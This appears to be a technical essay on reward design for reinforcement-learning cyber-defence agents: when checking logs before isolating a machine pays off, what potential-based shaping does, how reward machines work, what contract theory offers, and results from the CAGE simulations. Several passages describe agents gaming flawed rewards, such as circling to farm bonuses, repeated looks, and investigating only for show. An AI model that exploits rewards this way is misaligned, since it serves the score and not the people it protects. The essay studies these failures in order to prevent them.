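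Researchers have used checks of this kind on existing rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) set out eight simple sanity checks, applied them to the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars, and found several widespread design faults. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) scored fixed strategies for a model that can answer a question from memory or retrieve a document first, with a penalty for retrieving. Always retrieving raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but earned a slightly lower average reward than never retrieving (0.213 against 0.226). The best method they tested retrieved for about two thirds of the questions and earned 0.293.

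A scripted list covers only the strategies that somebody thought of. If the table had stopped after its fourth row, the cap would have seemed to produce nothing worse than a tie. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robot rewards based on camera images, instead uses runs from the initial policy. It scores a batch of them with the proposed reward, then compares the average for a known type of failure with the average for all runs. In one case, runs in which the robot went for the wrong object averaged 0.59, against 0.10 overall, which predicts that training would make this failure more common.

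The check needed 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and seven of the paper's nine predictions were made before the relevant training. For a security agent, the designer could collect a few hundred attempts, sort them by whether the agent looked before isolating, and compare the average scores. This would reveal habits the designer hadn't imagined. It would miss a shortcut that the initial model never tries but learns during training, so the scripted list is still useful.

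### When the look can be wrong

Real logs can fail to show an intruder or make a healthy machine look suspicious. The *sensitivity* of a log check, s, is the chance that it flags a compromised machine, and its *specificity*, t, is the chance that it clears a clean one. An agent that follows the result avoids only a fraction t of the false positives and fails to isolate a fraction 1 − s of the compromised machines.

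Medicine has worked on this problem for decades, because a doctor who suspects a disease can also treat at once, test first or do neither. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, give the expected value of an imperfect test that does some harm of its own. Leaving out the part of their model that represents the doctor's intuition, and using the symbols above, looking first beats acting at once when

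(1 − p)tL − p(1 − s)G > c

Suppose checking the logs correctly identifies 90% of compromised machines and 80% of clean ones. With G, L and c as before, looking first beats isolating at once only when p is below 0.6, compared with 0.8 for a perfect look. It beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.2. In the example with ten machines, the alert is right 60% of the time, so looking at the alerted machine first no longer has any advantage over isolating it at once, and both score 0.4.

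de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain why a test is useful only for a middle range of probabilities. Outside that range, neither result would change what the doctor should do. The same holds for the payroll server. If p is 0.9 and the logs look clean, the chance that the server is compromised is still about 53%. That is above one third, so the agent should isolate it anyway, and reading the logs has no value. An evidence bonus would reward the agent for reading them all the same.

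With these error rates, the useful range runs from 0.1 to 0.8 if the test carries no penalty. A penalty of 0.1 narrows it to between 0.2 and 0.6, which fits de Rooij and colleagues' warning that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even inside the range.

G now matters, unlike before, because a mistaken all-clear means a missed attack. If containing the attack were worth 5 instead of 1, looking first would be better than isolating at once only when p is below one third. Doctors' choices show a similar pattern. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds that researchers derived from South African clinicians' decisions about hypothetical HIV patients with possible tuberculosis. Treating without a test was justified only above a 97% probability of disease for a stable hospital inpatient, compared with 23% for an unstable one.

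The same review reports calculations that doctors should treat one form of tuberculosis once its probability reaches 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. Doctors may give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent, or the calculations may have left out real drawbacks of treatment. G and L imply thresholds in the same way, so a designer can check these payoffs by asking experienced analysts whether they would really disconnect a payroll server on a one-in-three chance.

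### Whether training finds the best strategy

These calculations identify the best-scoring strategy for an agent that knows p and properly uses what it finds, but they can't show whether training will produce such an agent.

Ding and colleagues tested the first assumption with a puzzle in which a prize lies in one of three boxes. The model can either guess or open a box to check it, which reduces the eventual reward. The best strategy is to guess once the probability that the prize is in the most likely box exceeds the fraction of the reward that would remain after another check. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when the prompt gave the probabilities and in 23% when it didn't. The model could do the arithmetic but needed to be given the probabilities, which alerts rarely include.

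Training did not remove the difficulty. In another task, the model had to load a data file in an unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or simply try some code, and the relative penalties for the two varied. GRPO raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model still always ran a test before trying any code, even when the penalty for trying code was small. Giving the model estimated probabilities during training led it to adapt to the penalties and raised the reward to 0.268. The untrained model had also tested first every time, so GRPO may have had no attempts that began with code to compare.

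The second assumption, that the agent uses what it finds, can also fail. In the earlier example, where the alert is right 60% of the time and the look is perfect, an agent that heeds the logs scores 0.5, one that reads them but isolates the machine regardless scores 0.3, and one that never looks scores 0.4. Looking therefore beats not looking only if the agent heeds the logs more than half the time. Below that rate, the reward discourages the agent from looking, so it also gets less practice using what it sees.

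*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents this trap in practice. The researchers trained models on tasks that require asking questions, such as interviewing a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis, and rewarded only the outcome. The reward rose during training, but the questions became no more informative. When the researchers replaced all the patient's answers with "Unknown", accuracy fell by about 11 points for the untrained model but only 5.5 for the trained one. The trained model did better overall, but it relied less on the patient's answers.

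A bonus could help an agent out of this trap. With B = 1.5, even an agent that ignores the logs scores 1.2 for looking, three times what it gets for isolating at once. It therefore keeps looking, and can then learn that using what the logs show scores another 0.2. The risk is that it learns to look but not to use what it finds.

GRPO can also change the threshold. The limit of p = 0.8 comes from averaging a small loss from looking first when the machine is compromised (0.1) with a larger gain when it is clean (0.4). GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the loss and the gain count equally. In groups that contain only these two behaviours, training then favours looking first only if more than half of the incidents are false alarms. For the alert that is right 60% of the time, looking first has the higher expected reward, but GRPO would push the agent towards isolating the machine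 at once.

Dr. GRPO would correct this because it skips the division, which keeps the limit at 0.8. A bonus for looking first or a flat charge for not looking would also work if it were larger than c, since looking first would then score higher in both kinds of incident. An extra penalty for unchecked errors would not correct the problem.

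## What reward-shaping theory allows an evidence bonus to do

A designer whose agent never investigates may add a bonus for investigating to speed up learning, without meaning to change which strategy is best. A theorem from 1999 identifies the bonuses that leave the best strategy unchanged. It also implies that if the basic reward favours blind containment, adding such a bonus won't change that.

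### Bonuses that leave the best strategy unchanged

The designer starts by giving every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for states that seem closer to success. An action that takes the agent from state s to state s' then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step of delay shrinks a reward. With γ = 1, there is no shrinking, and the agent simply earns the rise in potential or loses the fall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policies unchanged.

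To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of three steps, discounting the later ones:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel in an episode of any length. The agent doesn't choose where the episode starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

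The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Unless γ is below about 0.1, the shaping reward makes the agent prefer the ending with a reward of 0. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time.

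Suppose confirming an attack on the payroll server raises the potential from 0 to 1.5, with γ = 1. The agent earns 1.5 when it reads the logs, then loses 1.5 when it isolates the server and the episode ends. Reading the logs first still scores 0.8 in total, against 0.9 for isolating the server at once. In Cybersec OpenEnv, however, the agent keeps the +1.5 bonus. This amounts to giving the final state a potential of 1.5 if the agent confirmed the attack and 0 if it didn't, which is the mistake in Grześ's example.

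Ng and colleagues also proved that with any other kind of added reward, a designer who knows nothing more about the environment cannot rule out that a worse policy will earn the most reward. A bonus that the agent keeps may be harmless, but the designer has to work out its effect for the particular task.

### Telling a wrong objective from slow learning

When 90% of alerts are genuine, isolating at once earns 0.85 on average under Barnes's rewards and looking first earns 0.80. A potential-based bonus shifts both by the same amount, so isolating at once stays 0.05 ahead however large the potentials are. A bonus for confirmed containment can reverse the order because it changes the objective, but for the same reason it can also lower the true payoff. In the example of the fast-moving attacker, a bonus of 1.5 lowered it from 0.85 to 0.26.

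The designer therefore needs to know why the agent isn't looking. They can test this by running a scripted strategy that looks first and comparing its average reward with the trained agent's. If the script scores higher, the reward already favours looking and training has failed to find the better strategy. If the trained agent scores higher, the reward favours blind containment, and the designer has to change the reward or the mix of training incidents. The reward probably favoured blind containment in the second Cybersec OpenEnv shortcut, since isolating the first machine on the list ended the attack at once and earned the full bonus for a clean finish.

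Potential-based shaping is meant to speed up slow learning by giving the agent a head start. Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate of the return from each action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several of these methods, adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as using the potentials as starting estimates. But *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that badly chosen potentials can slow learning by any amount, even though the best policy stays the same.

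A potential-based bonus has no effect in the basic form of GRPO. Attempts at the same task all begin in the same state, so the bonus adds the same constant to each attempt's total reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. *PhysEDA* (2026), which uses shaping to train a chip-design system, makes a similar point: its training method subtracts an average, which cancels the starting potential. To have any effect, the bonus needs a method that scores individual steps, such as the step-by-step variant of GRPO.

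A mismatch in discounting can turn the bonus into a small penalty. If the designer calculates it with γ = 0.9 but GRPO sums the rewards without discounting, confirming the attack adds 1.35 and isolating the server then subtracts 1.5, so investigating first lowers the agent's total reward by 0.15.

The bonus can also be temporary. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which shrinks the added reward to zero during training. While the bonus lasts, it can differ between attempts, so GRPO can learn from it. This could help an agent that avoids looking because it doesn't yet use what it finds. For the alert that is right 60% of the time, the agent could learn to use the logs while the bonus lasted, and looking first would still be the better strategy afterwards (0.5 against 0.4). For an alert that is right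 90% of the time, blind containment would become the best strategy again once the bonus was removed.

### Giving the reward a memory

A rule such as "contain X only after confirming X" needs a *non-Markovian* reward, one that depends on the history of the episode as well as the current state of the network.

The usual solution is to add the relevant history to the state. In an experiment where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, Ng and colleagues enlarged the state to record which flags the agent had already picked up (Klassen, 2016, slides for *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

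*Reward Machines* (2020) provides a general way to write such rules. A *reward machine* is a small set of states. Events in the environment trigger moves between states, and each move has a reward. The following machine applies a gate on finding to the payroll server, and its bonus is added to the ordinary reward.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Logs show no intruder | Checked | 0 |
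| Unchecked | Logs confirm an intruder | Confirmed | 0 |
| Unchecked | Agent isolates the server | Contained | 0 |
| Checked | A later look confirms an intruder | Confirmed | 0 |
| Checked | Agent isolates the server | Contained | 0 |
| Confirmed | Agent isolates the server | Contained | 1.5 |

To implement a gate on looking, the designer would also put 1.5 in the fifth row. A flat penalty for unchecked action would be a negative number in the third row. This machine can't implement a gate on use, because its events record what the agent did and what the logs contained, but not whether the logs influenced the agent's decision.

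Each server needs its own copy of the machine, or an agent could confirm an attack on one server and collect the bonus for isolating another. For ten servers, ten copies are easy to run side by side, whereas a single machine covering every combination of server states would need more than a million states. An intruder may also reach a server after the agent has cleared it, so the designer might add a rule that returns a server to "unchecked" when a new alert arrives.

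The agent needs the same information, or two situations that look identical to it will earn different rewards. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that the combined problem becomes Markovian again if each observation includes the correct state of the reward machine. A language model can usually see its earlier tool calls, but it may not keep track of what they imply, and training may not teach it to. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which a language-model agent had to follow a hidden state machine. A probe could read the hidden state from the model about as well after reinforcement learning as before. A designer can avoid relying on the model to keep track by listing the checked and confirmed servers in every observation.

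The table assumes that the training environment can detect when the logs confirm an intruder. If it can't do so with certainty, it can assign a probability to each state of the reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does this and averages the states' potentials, weighted by their probabilities. If "confirmed" has a potential of 1.5, "checked" has a potential of 0, and the server has a 70% chance of belonging in "confirmed" and a 30% chance of belonging in "checked", the average potential is 1.05.

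The theorem still applies when shaping uses a memory. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies fixed potentials on the states of a reward machine as ordinary potential-based shaping with a larger state. The bonus in the table changes the objective because the agent keeps it after the episode ends.

### Collecting the same bonus again and again

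Suppose a designer gives a reward of 0.15 for each look and 1.0 for solving the incident. Twenty looks add up to 3.0, three times the reward for solving it. An agent with time for both would get the most reward by looking until the last possible step and only then containing the attack, which leaves the attacker free in the meantime. Barnes's penalty of 0.1 per step would still leave a net reward of 0.05 for each look.

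In the best-known case of this, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

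Klassen gives an example in which every move loses 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then earn 1 in total, so with unlimited time the agent can earn more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. With a potential-based bonus, the move back loses 3 as well as the usual 1, so the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

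The simplest remedy is to give the bonus only once for each item. A reward machine can do this by attaching the bonus to the move from "unchecked" to "checked", which happens only once. *RLAF* (2025) rewards progress in a similar way, with 5 points for each subgoal completed in the right order and 10 for finishing the task. This caps the total bonus, but the cap may still be too high. With ten machines on the network, an agent could earn 1.5 for looking at all of them, more than it would earn for solving the incident. The designer also has to define an item. If each new query counts as one, the agent can query the same log one hour at a time and collect a bonus for each query.

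Penalising repeated checks, as *Search-G1* does, discourages that kind of slicing if the environment can recognise it. But when evidence is unreliable, repeating a check is often right. In the tiger problem, a heavy penalty for listening again would make the agent open a door too soon. A similar penalty would discourage a security agent from rechecking a server that an intruder may have reached since the last check.

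A third possibility is to use a potential to reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty. The potential is the probability the agent assigns to the more likely state of the server, compromised or clean. For the alert that is right 60% of the time, a perfect look raises the potential from 0.6 to 1 and earns 0.4. A second look earns nothing because the agent already knows the state. If new activity makes the agent less sure, the potential falls and the agent loses reward, so it can't gain reward overall by becoming uncertain and investigating again.

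Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, tried potentials of this kind on a problem much like investigating before containing. An agent on a grid can check rocks of unknown quality before sampling them. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. When the agent planned only a few steps ahead, it tended to take the certain reward for leaving. It earned much more of the original reward with potentials that discouraged leaving before it was sure about every rock. Checking was already worthwhile in that problem, but the agent didn't plan far enough ahead to account for that. The potentials would not have helped if leaving at once had been the best strategy.

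Language models don't normally keep an explicit probability for each server, so the designer needs another way to measure certainty. The model's stated confidence is risky to use because training changes it. Bahrpeyma warns that when the potential depends on the learner, the usual guarantee about the original task no longer follows. A simulator can avoid this problem by calculating the probability from the logs the agent has read.

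Rewarding lower uncertainty directly, without potentials, brings back the bicycle problem. An agent that earns a reward for each reduction in uncertainty, and loses nothing for an increase, could collect more reward by letting an intruder move around and create more to find out. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) gives an example in which a robot rewarded for information gain prefers a risky action, and rewards low remaining uncertainty instead. The size of the reward is another difficulty, since designers usually tune it by hand for each task. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) derives a fixed weight by measuring information and task success in the same units. The designer would still have to express the harm from isolating a healthy payroll server in those units, which may be no easier than choosing a weight.

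It may be simpler to reward accurate predictions. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) describes a method by Spaan and colleagues in which the agent predicts the hidden state and earns a reward if it is right. A security agent could give a verdict on each server before acting and receive one reward per server. Investigating would then increase its reward only where it made the verdict more accurate. An agent that was already 90% sure would gain little from investigating further, and one that read the logs carelessly would lose some of the reward.

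### When paying for the outcome is enough

Economists have studied much the same problem in contracts with human experts. An investor can see what an adviser recommends and how the investment turns out, but not how carefully the adviser researched it. In *Contracts for acquiring information*, Clark and Reggiani (2021) trace the formal study of such contracts to Demski and Sappington's 1987 work.

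In one of their examples, a safe asset is worth 5, and a risky one will be worth 10 with probability one third and otherwise nothing. Without research, the safe asset is the better choice, because the risky one is worth only 3.33 on average. An adviser who knew the outcome in advance could raise the average payoff to 6.67. Suppose the adviser pays the investor a fixed fee and keeps all the proceeds, which economists call "selling the firm". The adviser then receives the whole gain of 1.67 and so has exactly the right incentive to do the research, and the investor doesn't need to watch.

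This arrangement fails if the contract can't make the adviser lose money. An adviser who buys the risky asset and gets nothing would still owe the fee, but *limited liability* prevents the investor from collecting it. The adviser's payoff then can't fall below zero, which can weaken the reason to investigate.

A training environment has no wage bill and no legal limit on penalties, so the designer can make the agent bear the full consequences of its actions. A realistic penalty for false positives may therefore be the only incentive the agent needs. Capping penalties reintroduces limited liability, which is why the cap favoured isolating machines without checking them first in the ten-machine example.

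Outcome payments also offer some protection against unforeseen strategies. Carroll (2013), in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, considers an employer who pays a worker one third of whatever the work produces. The employer knows of one method that produces 90 on average and takes effort worth 10 to the worker, who therefore receives 30 and gains 20. The worker will switch to an unknown method only if it also brings a gain of at least 20. The worker's third must then average at least 20, so the employer's two thirds must average at least 40. A separate bonus for investigating would weaken this guarantee, because an agent could earn it without protecting the network.

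*Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) shows that when an expert is hired to gather information, the contract with the best guarantee is a variation on this one. The expert picks from a limited set of decisions and receives a share of what that pick would have earned. Limiting the choice reduces what the employer has to pay while respecting limited liability, so a designer who can set penalties freely has less need to limit the choice.

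### When the reward has to cover the investigation itself

All these contracts require the truth to become known eventually. That always happens in a simulator, but a company may never learn whether a server it isolated was compromised. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) studies contracts that rely on a noisy signal of the truth. If many observations of the signal would be enough to tell the possible situations apart, the employer can still motivate any investigation the expert is able to carry out, though the payments may have to be very large.

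Suppose a later review of each incident reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time, and the agent earns a reward when its verdict matches the review. A correct verdict then earns the reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, so being right raises the expected reward by only 40% of its full value. The designer has to make the reward 2.5 times as large to restore the incentive a perfect review would give. If the review is right 55% of the time, the reward has to be ten times as large. If it is right only half the time, no reward for matching it gives the agent a reason to investigate, and the designer has to reward the investigation itself.

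Whether a reward can make an agent investigate also depends on what the agent already believes. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that an expert with a very extreme opinion may be too expensive to motivate. An agent that is 99% certain each alert is real expects to avoid a false positive only once in a hundred checks. Under Barnes's rewards, the extra penalty for an unchecked error would have to exceed 9.5 to make that agent check.

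A buyer can pay less for work it can observe. In *Brave New Data*, the economist Zou (2026) models an expert who searches for proof that a claim is true. An effort of q costs the expert kq²/2, where a higher k means a harder search. A buyer who can watch the effort only has to repay that cost, but a buyer who sees only the proof has to offer a reward W for it that makes the effort worthwhile. If the claim is true with probability μ, the expert finds proof with probability μq, and the expert's best effort is q = μW/k. The buyer then pays μqW on average, which equals kq², twice the cost of the effort.

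A security agent falls between these two cases because the environment records every log query but not how carefully the agent reads the result. A gate on looking rewards the queries, whereas a gate on finding rewards proof, as in Zou's model, where the expert can withhold evidence but can't invent it.

In the model, when the buyer knows what the expert already believes, the most useful search is for proof of the less likely possibility, because only that proof would change the decision. If an alert is 90% likely to be genuine, the agent should therefore look for evidence that the server is clean. A bonus for confirmed containment instead rewards evidence that the alert is genuine, which would not change what the agent does.

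When the expert's beliefs are private, Zou finds that the buyer should reward both kinds of proof equally if searching is cheap, but only one kind if it is expensive. Rewarding only one kind saves money because, at the point where the buyer should switch, the chance of having to pay falls from about 73% to 45%. Training rewards aren't money, so a designer could reward cleared servers as well as confirmed attacks. But that would make unnecessary checking worse. For an alert with a 5% chance of being real, a bonus of 1.5 for confirmed attacks alone makes a look worth 0.025 on average. Giving the same bonus for either finding makes it worth 1.45.

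When searching is very expensive, even the best contract in Zou's model pays for some searches that can't change the decision, because the same reward motivates other experts whose findings do matter. A designer with a simulator can instead limit the bonus to alerts where the logs could change the right decision, because the simulator's settings determine how often each type of alert is genuine and how reliable the logs are.

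## Simulation studies that change only the penalties for acting

The main alternative to an evidence-gated reward is a simpler design that sets accurate penalties for false positives and missed attacks and leaves the agent to investigate whenever doing so raises its expected reward. The designer doesn't have to define what counts as a check, so the agent has no reason to perform one for show. The agent can also act at once when delay would do more harm than a mistake. Several simulation studies have varied the penalties and recorded how trained defenders responded, but few gave the agent much reason to investigate.

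### The case for pricing only outcomes

CAGE Challenge 2, a public contest in automated network defence, has a reward of this kind. An attacker starts on an office computer in a simulated company and tries to reach an important operational server. The defender can use Remove to clear malware from a machine, but this fails once the attacker has full control of it. Restore, the closest action to containment, returns the machine to a safe state but interrupts its users. The defender can also set up decoys or use Analyse, which *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes as an in-depth view of one machine.

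Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, list the contest's penalties. Restore has a penalty of 1, and every other action has none. The penalty for a compromised machine is 0.1 per step if it is an office computer and 1 per step if it is one of the company's main servers. Disruption of the operational server has a penalty of 10 per step.

Analyse therefore takes the defender only time, and in Le and Stadler's model it always reveals whether the attacker has access to the machine. Analysing an office computer before restoring it raises the reward by 1 if the computer is clean and lowers it by 0.1 if it is compromised. By the earlier condition for when looking is worthwhile, the defender should analyse first whenever the chance of compromise is below about 91%. For a main server, where the penalty for delay is larger, the limit is 50%.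 Both figures assume that the attacker doesn't spread further during the extra step. The best strategy should therefore include some investigation, even though the reward has no term for it.

Le and Stadler also improved the defender's use of evidence without changing the reward. Their agent keeps a set of guesses about the network's hidden state and discards those that don't fit what it observes. Against an attacker that explores the whole network, it averaged −11.56 over 100 steps, compared with −16.6 for the top entry on the contest's leaderboard. They don't report how often their agent used Analyse.

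Even when the penalties are accurate, an agent may undervalue looking, as Eck and colleagues' short-sighted planner did. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes a related problem in agents that plan by simulating possible futures. These agents tend to explore other options more thoroughly than looking, because looking helps only if the right sequence of actions follows.

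The designer also has to know what the penalties are. In the fourth CAGE challenge, the simulator deducts a point for every Restore, but *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) points out that the reward tables in the contest's documentation omit this deduction. Anyone calculating the best strategy from those tables would assume that restoring carries no penalty.

### Making the penalties larger or smaller

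In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained the contest's winning agent with different rewards. The agent was a small neural network trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that uses a second network to predict the expected return. They trained 15 copies with each reward and scored them all on the original reward. The table gives average scores over 100 steps against two attackers, one that heads straight for the operational server and one that explores.

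| Training reward | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties (0.1, 1 and 10) | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Only the two larger penalties multiplied by 10 | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| +0.1 for each step without a penalty | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| +1 for each step without a penalty | −15.85 | −17.21 |
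| Original penalties plus a curiosity bonus | −18.13 | −18.97 |

Dividing every penalty by 10 leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged, so the collapse against the exploring attacker was a failure of learning. Multiplying only the larger penalties changes the ranking. If the penalty for Restore rose with the others, restoring an office computer carried the same penalty as leaving it compromised for 100 steps, up from 10. The agent could have learned to leave such computers alone, but the paper doesn't report which actions the agents took.

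Bates and colleagues conclude that the positive rewards did not lead agents to avoid scanning machines that might be compromised. The simulator penalises a compromise whether or not the defender has found it, so an agent can't gain reward by failing to look. A company that rewarded its agent for every hour without a *detected* intrusion would give it an incentive not to look.

The curiosity bonus was the only reward in the study that resembled a reward for investigating. It grows with the agent's error in predicting what will happen next, so the agent can earn it from a surprising success by the attacker as easily as from a useful discovery about a suspect machine. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against rewarding relevant checks. The agents could use Analyse and a broader Monitor action under every reward, but without counts of how often they used either, we can't tell from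 the scores whether any reward led them to investigate before intervening.

### Simple rewards against detailed ones

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) did count actions. They compared *dense* rewards, which give the agent feedback at almost every step, with *sparse* rewards, which give feedback in only one or two situations. They trained 25 agents per reward in each setting and tested each agent over 1,000 episodes. To compare agents fairly, they counted compromised machines directly, including any that the attacker took and the defender recovered within one step.

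One of the simulators, Yawning Titan, has networks of 2 to 50 machines and lets the agent scan them without penalty. But the agent can already see which machines are compromised, so it learns nothing new by scanning. These results are evidence about caution, not about investigating before acting.

Two of the dense rewards differ only in their penalties for acting. Both deduct 1 for each compromised machine, but one also deducts 0.5 per restore and 0.25 per decoy. These penalties reduced restores per 100 steps from 88 to 81 when the attacker moved first in each step, and from 60 to 41 when the defender moved first. The agents mostly placed decoys instead, and the average number of scans stayed below 1.4 in every setting.

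It is unclear whether the penalties for acting made the network less secure. The paper's summary gives averages of 6.29 compromised machines without these penalties and 6.21 with them, but its results by network size average 7.63 with them. Sparse rewards did much better. A reward of +1 for each step with no compromised machines led to an average of 2.69, and adding a penalty of 1 when every machine was compromised lowered the average to 2.00.

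The other simulator, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of CAGE Challenge 2. It hides some of the attacker's progress and offers an Analyse action, so the agent has something to investigate. The next table shows averages per 100-step episode against the direct attacker, except for compromised machines, which are averaged per step. The sparse bonus here is +1 for each step on which the network is clean and the attacker has not got beyond the office computers. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the restores, removals and decoys that the paper lists.

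| Training reward | Compromised machines | Restores | Disruptions of the operational server | Steps left for Analyse and everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contest penalties | 1.41 | 85.6 | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| Sparse bonus | 1.29 | 66.3 | 0.28 | 10.8 |
| Sparse bonus and penalty for disruption | 1.35 | 75.2 | 2.56 | 7.0 |
| Penalty for disruption only | 2.77 | 28.6 | 4.93 | 41.5 |

Bates and colleagues left Analyse out of their action counts, but the last column puts an upper limit on how often agents used it. Agents trained on the standard penalties could have used Analyse at most once for every 16 restores, and agents trained on the sparse bonus at most once for every six. They may have relied on alerts, which the simulator sends without the agent having to act, but they can't have examined machines individually before most restores unless a single use of Analyse informed many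 restores.

Bates and colleagues emphasise that the sparse bonus led to fewer restores without penalising them. It also kept the attacker away from the more important machines. But 66 restores in 100 steps would still be intolerable in most companies. In the worst 5% of results, an average of about 3.1 machines were compromised under the sparse bonus, compared with 2.0 under the standard penalties.

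The agents trained on the standard penalties also scored poorly on the reward they were trained on. They averaged −0.99 per step, or about −99 per episode, mostly from the penalty for restoring. Against the same type of attacker, Le and Stadler's agent averaged −12.82 per episode. Since each restore carries a penalty of 1 and nothing earns a positive reward, that agent must have averaged fewer than 13 restores per episode. An agent can therefore score better under the standard penalties by restoring far less than the 2026 agents did, but those agents didn't learn to do so. Bates and colleagues used mostly default training settings and suggest that tuning could help. Their comparison is good evidence that the sparse bonus is easier to learn from, but it doesn't show how a well-trained agent would behave under the standard penalties.

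They also fault the penalties because restoring an office computer is penalized as much as leaving it compromised for ten steps, which discourages the defending agents from acting where the attack begins. The agents mostly restored the main servers instead.

Agents penalised only for the final disaster restored machines least often and let the attacker disrupt the operational server about five times per episode. The authors note that this penalty also becomes rarer as the agent improves, so the agent has less to learn from.

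### When restoring has no price

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) compared agents in the fourth CAGE challenge, where Analyse takes two steps and Restore takes five. Standard PPO agents, trained with a penalty for restoring, learned to do less restoring and traffic blocking. Agents trained on a replacement reward without that penalty learned to do more of both. On the challenge's own reward, they averaged −6,300, compared with −2,825 for the standard agents. This was barely better than doing nothing (−6,650) and worse than acting at random (−5,150).

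This looks like over-reaction caused by the lack of a penalty for restores, but the replacement reward also ignored whether employees could reach the services they needed. A further result makes the missing penalty a less likely explanation. Dudman and Bull trained another agent on the same replacement reward but gave it different actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", with software choosing the machine from the intrusion alerts. This agent averaged −2,048 and acted on only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for the standard agents.

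That design ties containment to evidence through the actions available to the agent, without changing the reward. It can prevent the agent from restoring a machine with no alerts while another has several. It doesn't make the agent investigate whether an alert is true, and the paper doesn't report how often the agent used Analyse before Restore.

### Contain or allow, with no way to look

*Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around Splunk, a platform for searching security logs. A PPO agent receives a summary of each five-minute window of network traffic and chooses to contain it or allow it. The agent has no investigative action. Language models and human analysts examine the windows it flags, but only after it decides. Because analysts do the blocking, "contain" works more like a request for investigation.

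The earlier threshold for isolating a machine without looking applies here too, with two more terms: a reward *d* for allowing harmless traffic and a penalty *e* for a missed attack. If the agent earns *a* for containing an attack and loses *b* for a false positive, it should contain when the probability of an attack is above

(b + d) ÷ (a + b + d + e)

If all four values are 1, the threshold is 50%. Increasing only the false-positive penalty to 3 raises the threshold to 67%, and increasing only the missed-attack penalty to 3 lowers it to 33%, but neither change gives the agent more information.

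Sahay and colleagues tested four sets of rewards, called Modes A to D, but did not publish the reward values. In the table, *precision* is the share of contained windows that were malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious windows that the agent contained.

| Mode | Public data: precision, recall | Simulated attacks: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| A: missed attacks cost more | about 0.85, 0.85 | 0.636, 0.998 |
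| B: false positives cost more | about 0.85, 0.873 | 0.976, 0.495 |
| C: balanced | 0.830, 0.744 | 0.645, 0.998 |
| D: balanced, with random noise | about 0.82, 0.82 | 0.926, 0.696 |

On the simulated attacks, Modes A and B behaved as the formula predicts. Under Mode A, the agent caught almost all the malicious windows, but more than a third of its containments were of harmless ones. Under Mode B, it had almost no false positives but missed half the malicious windows. An agent that could investigate might have avoided some errors of both kinds.

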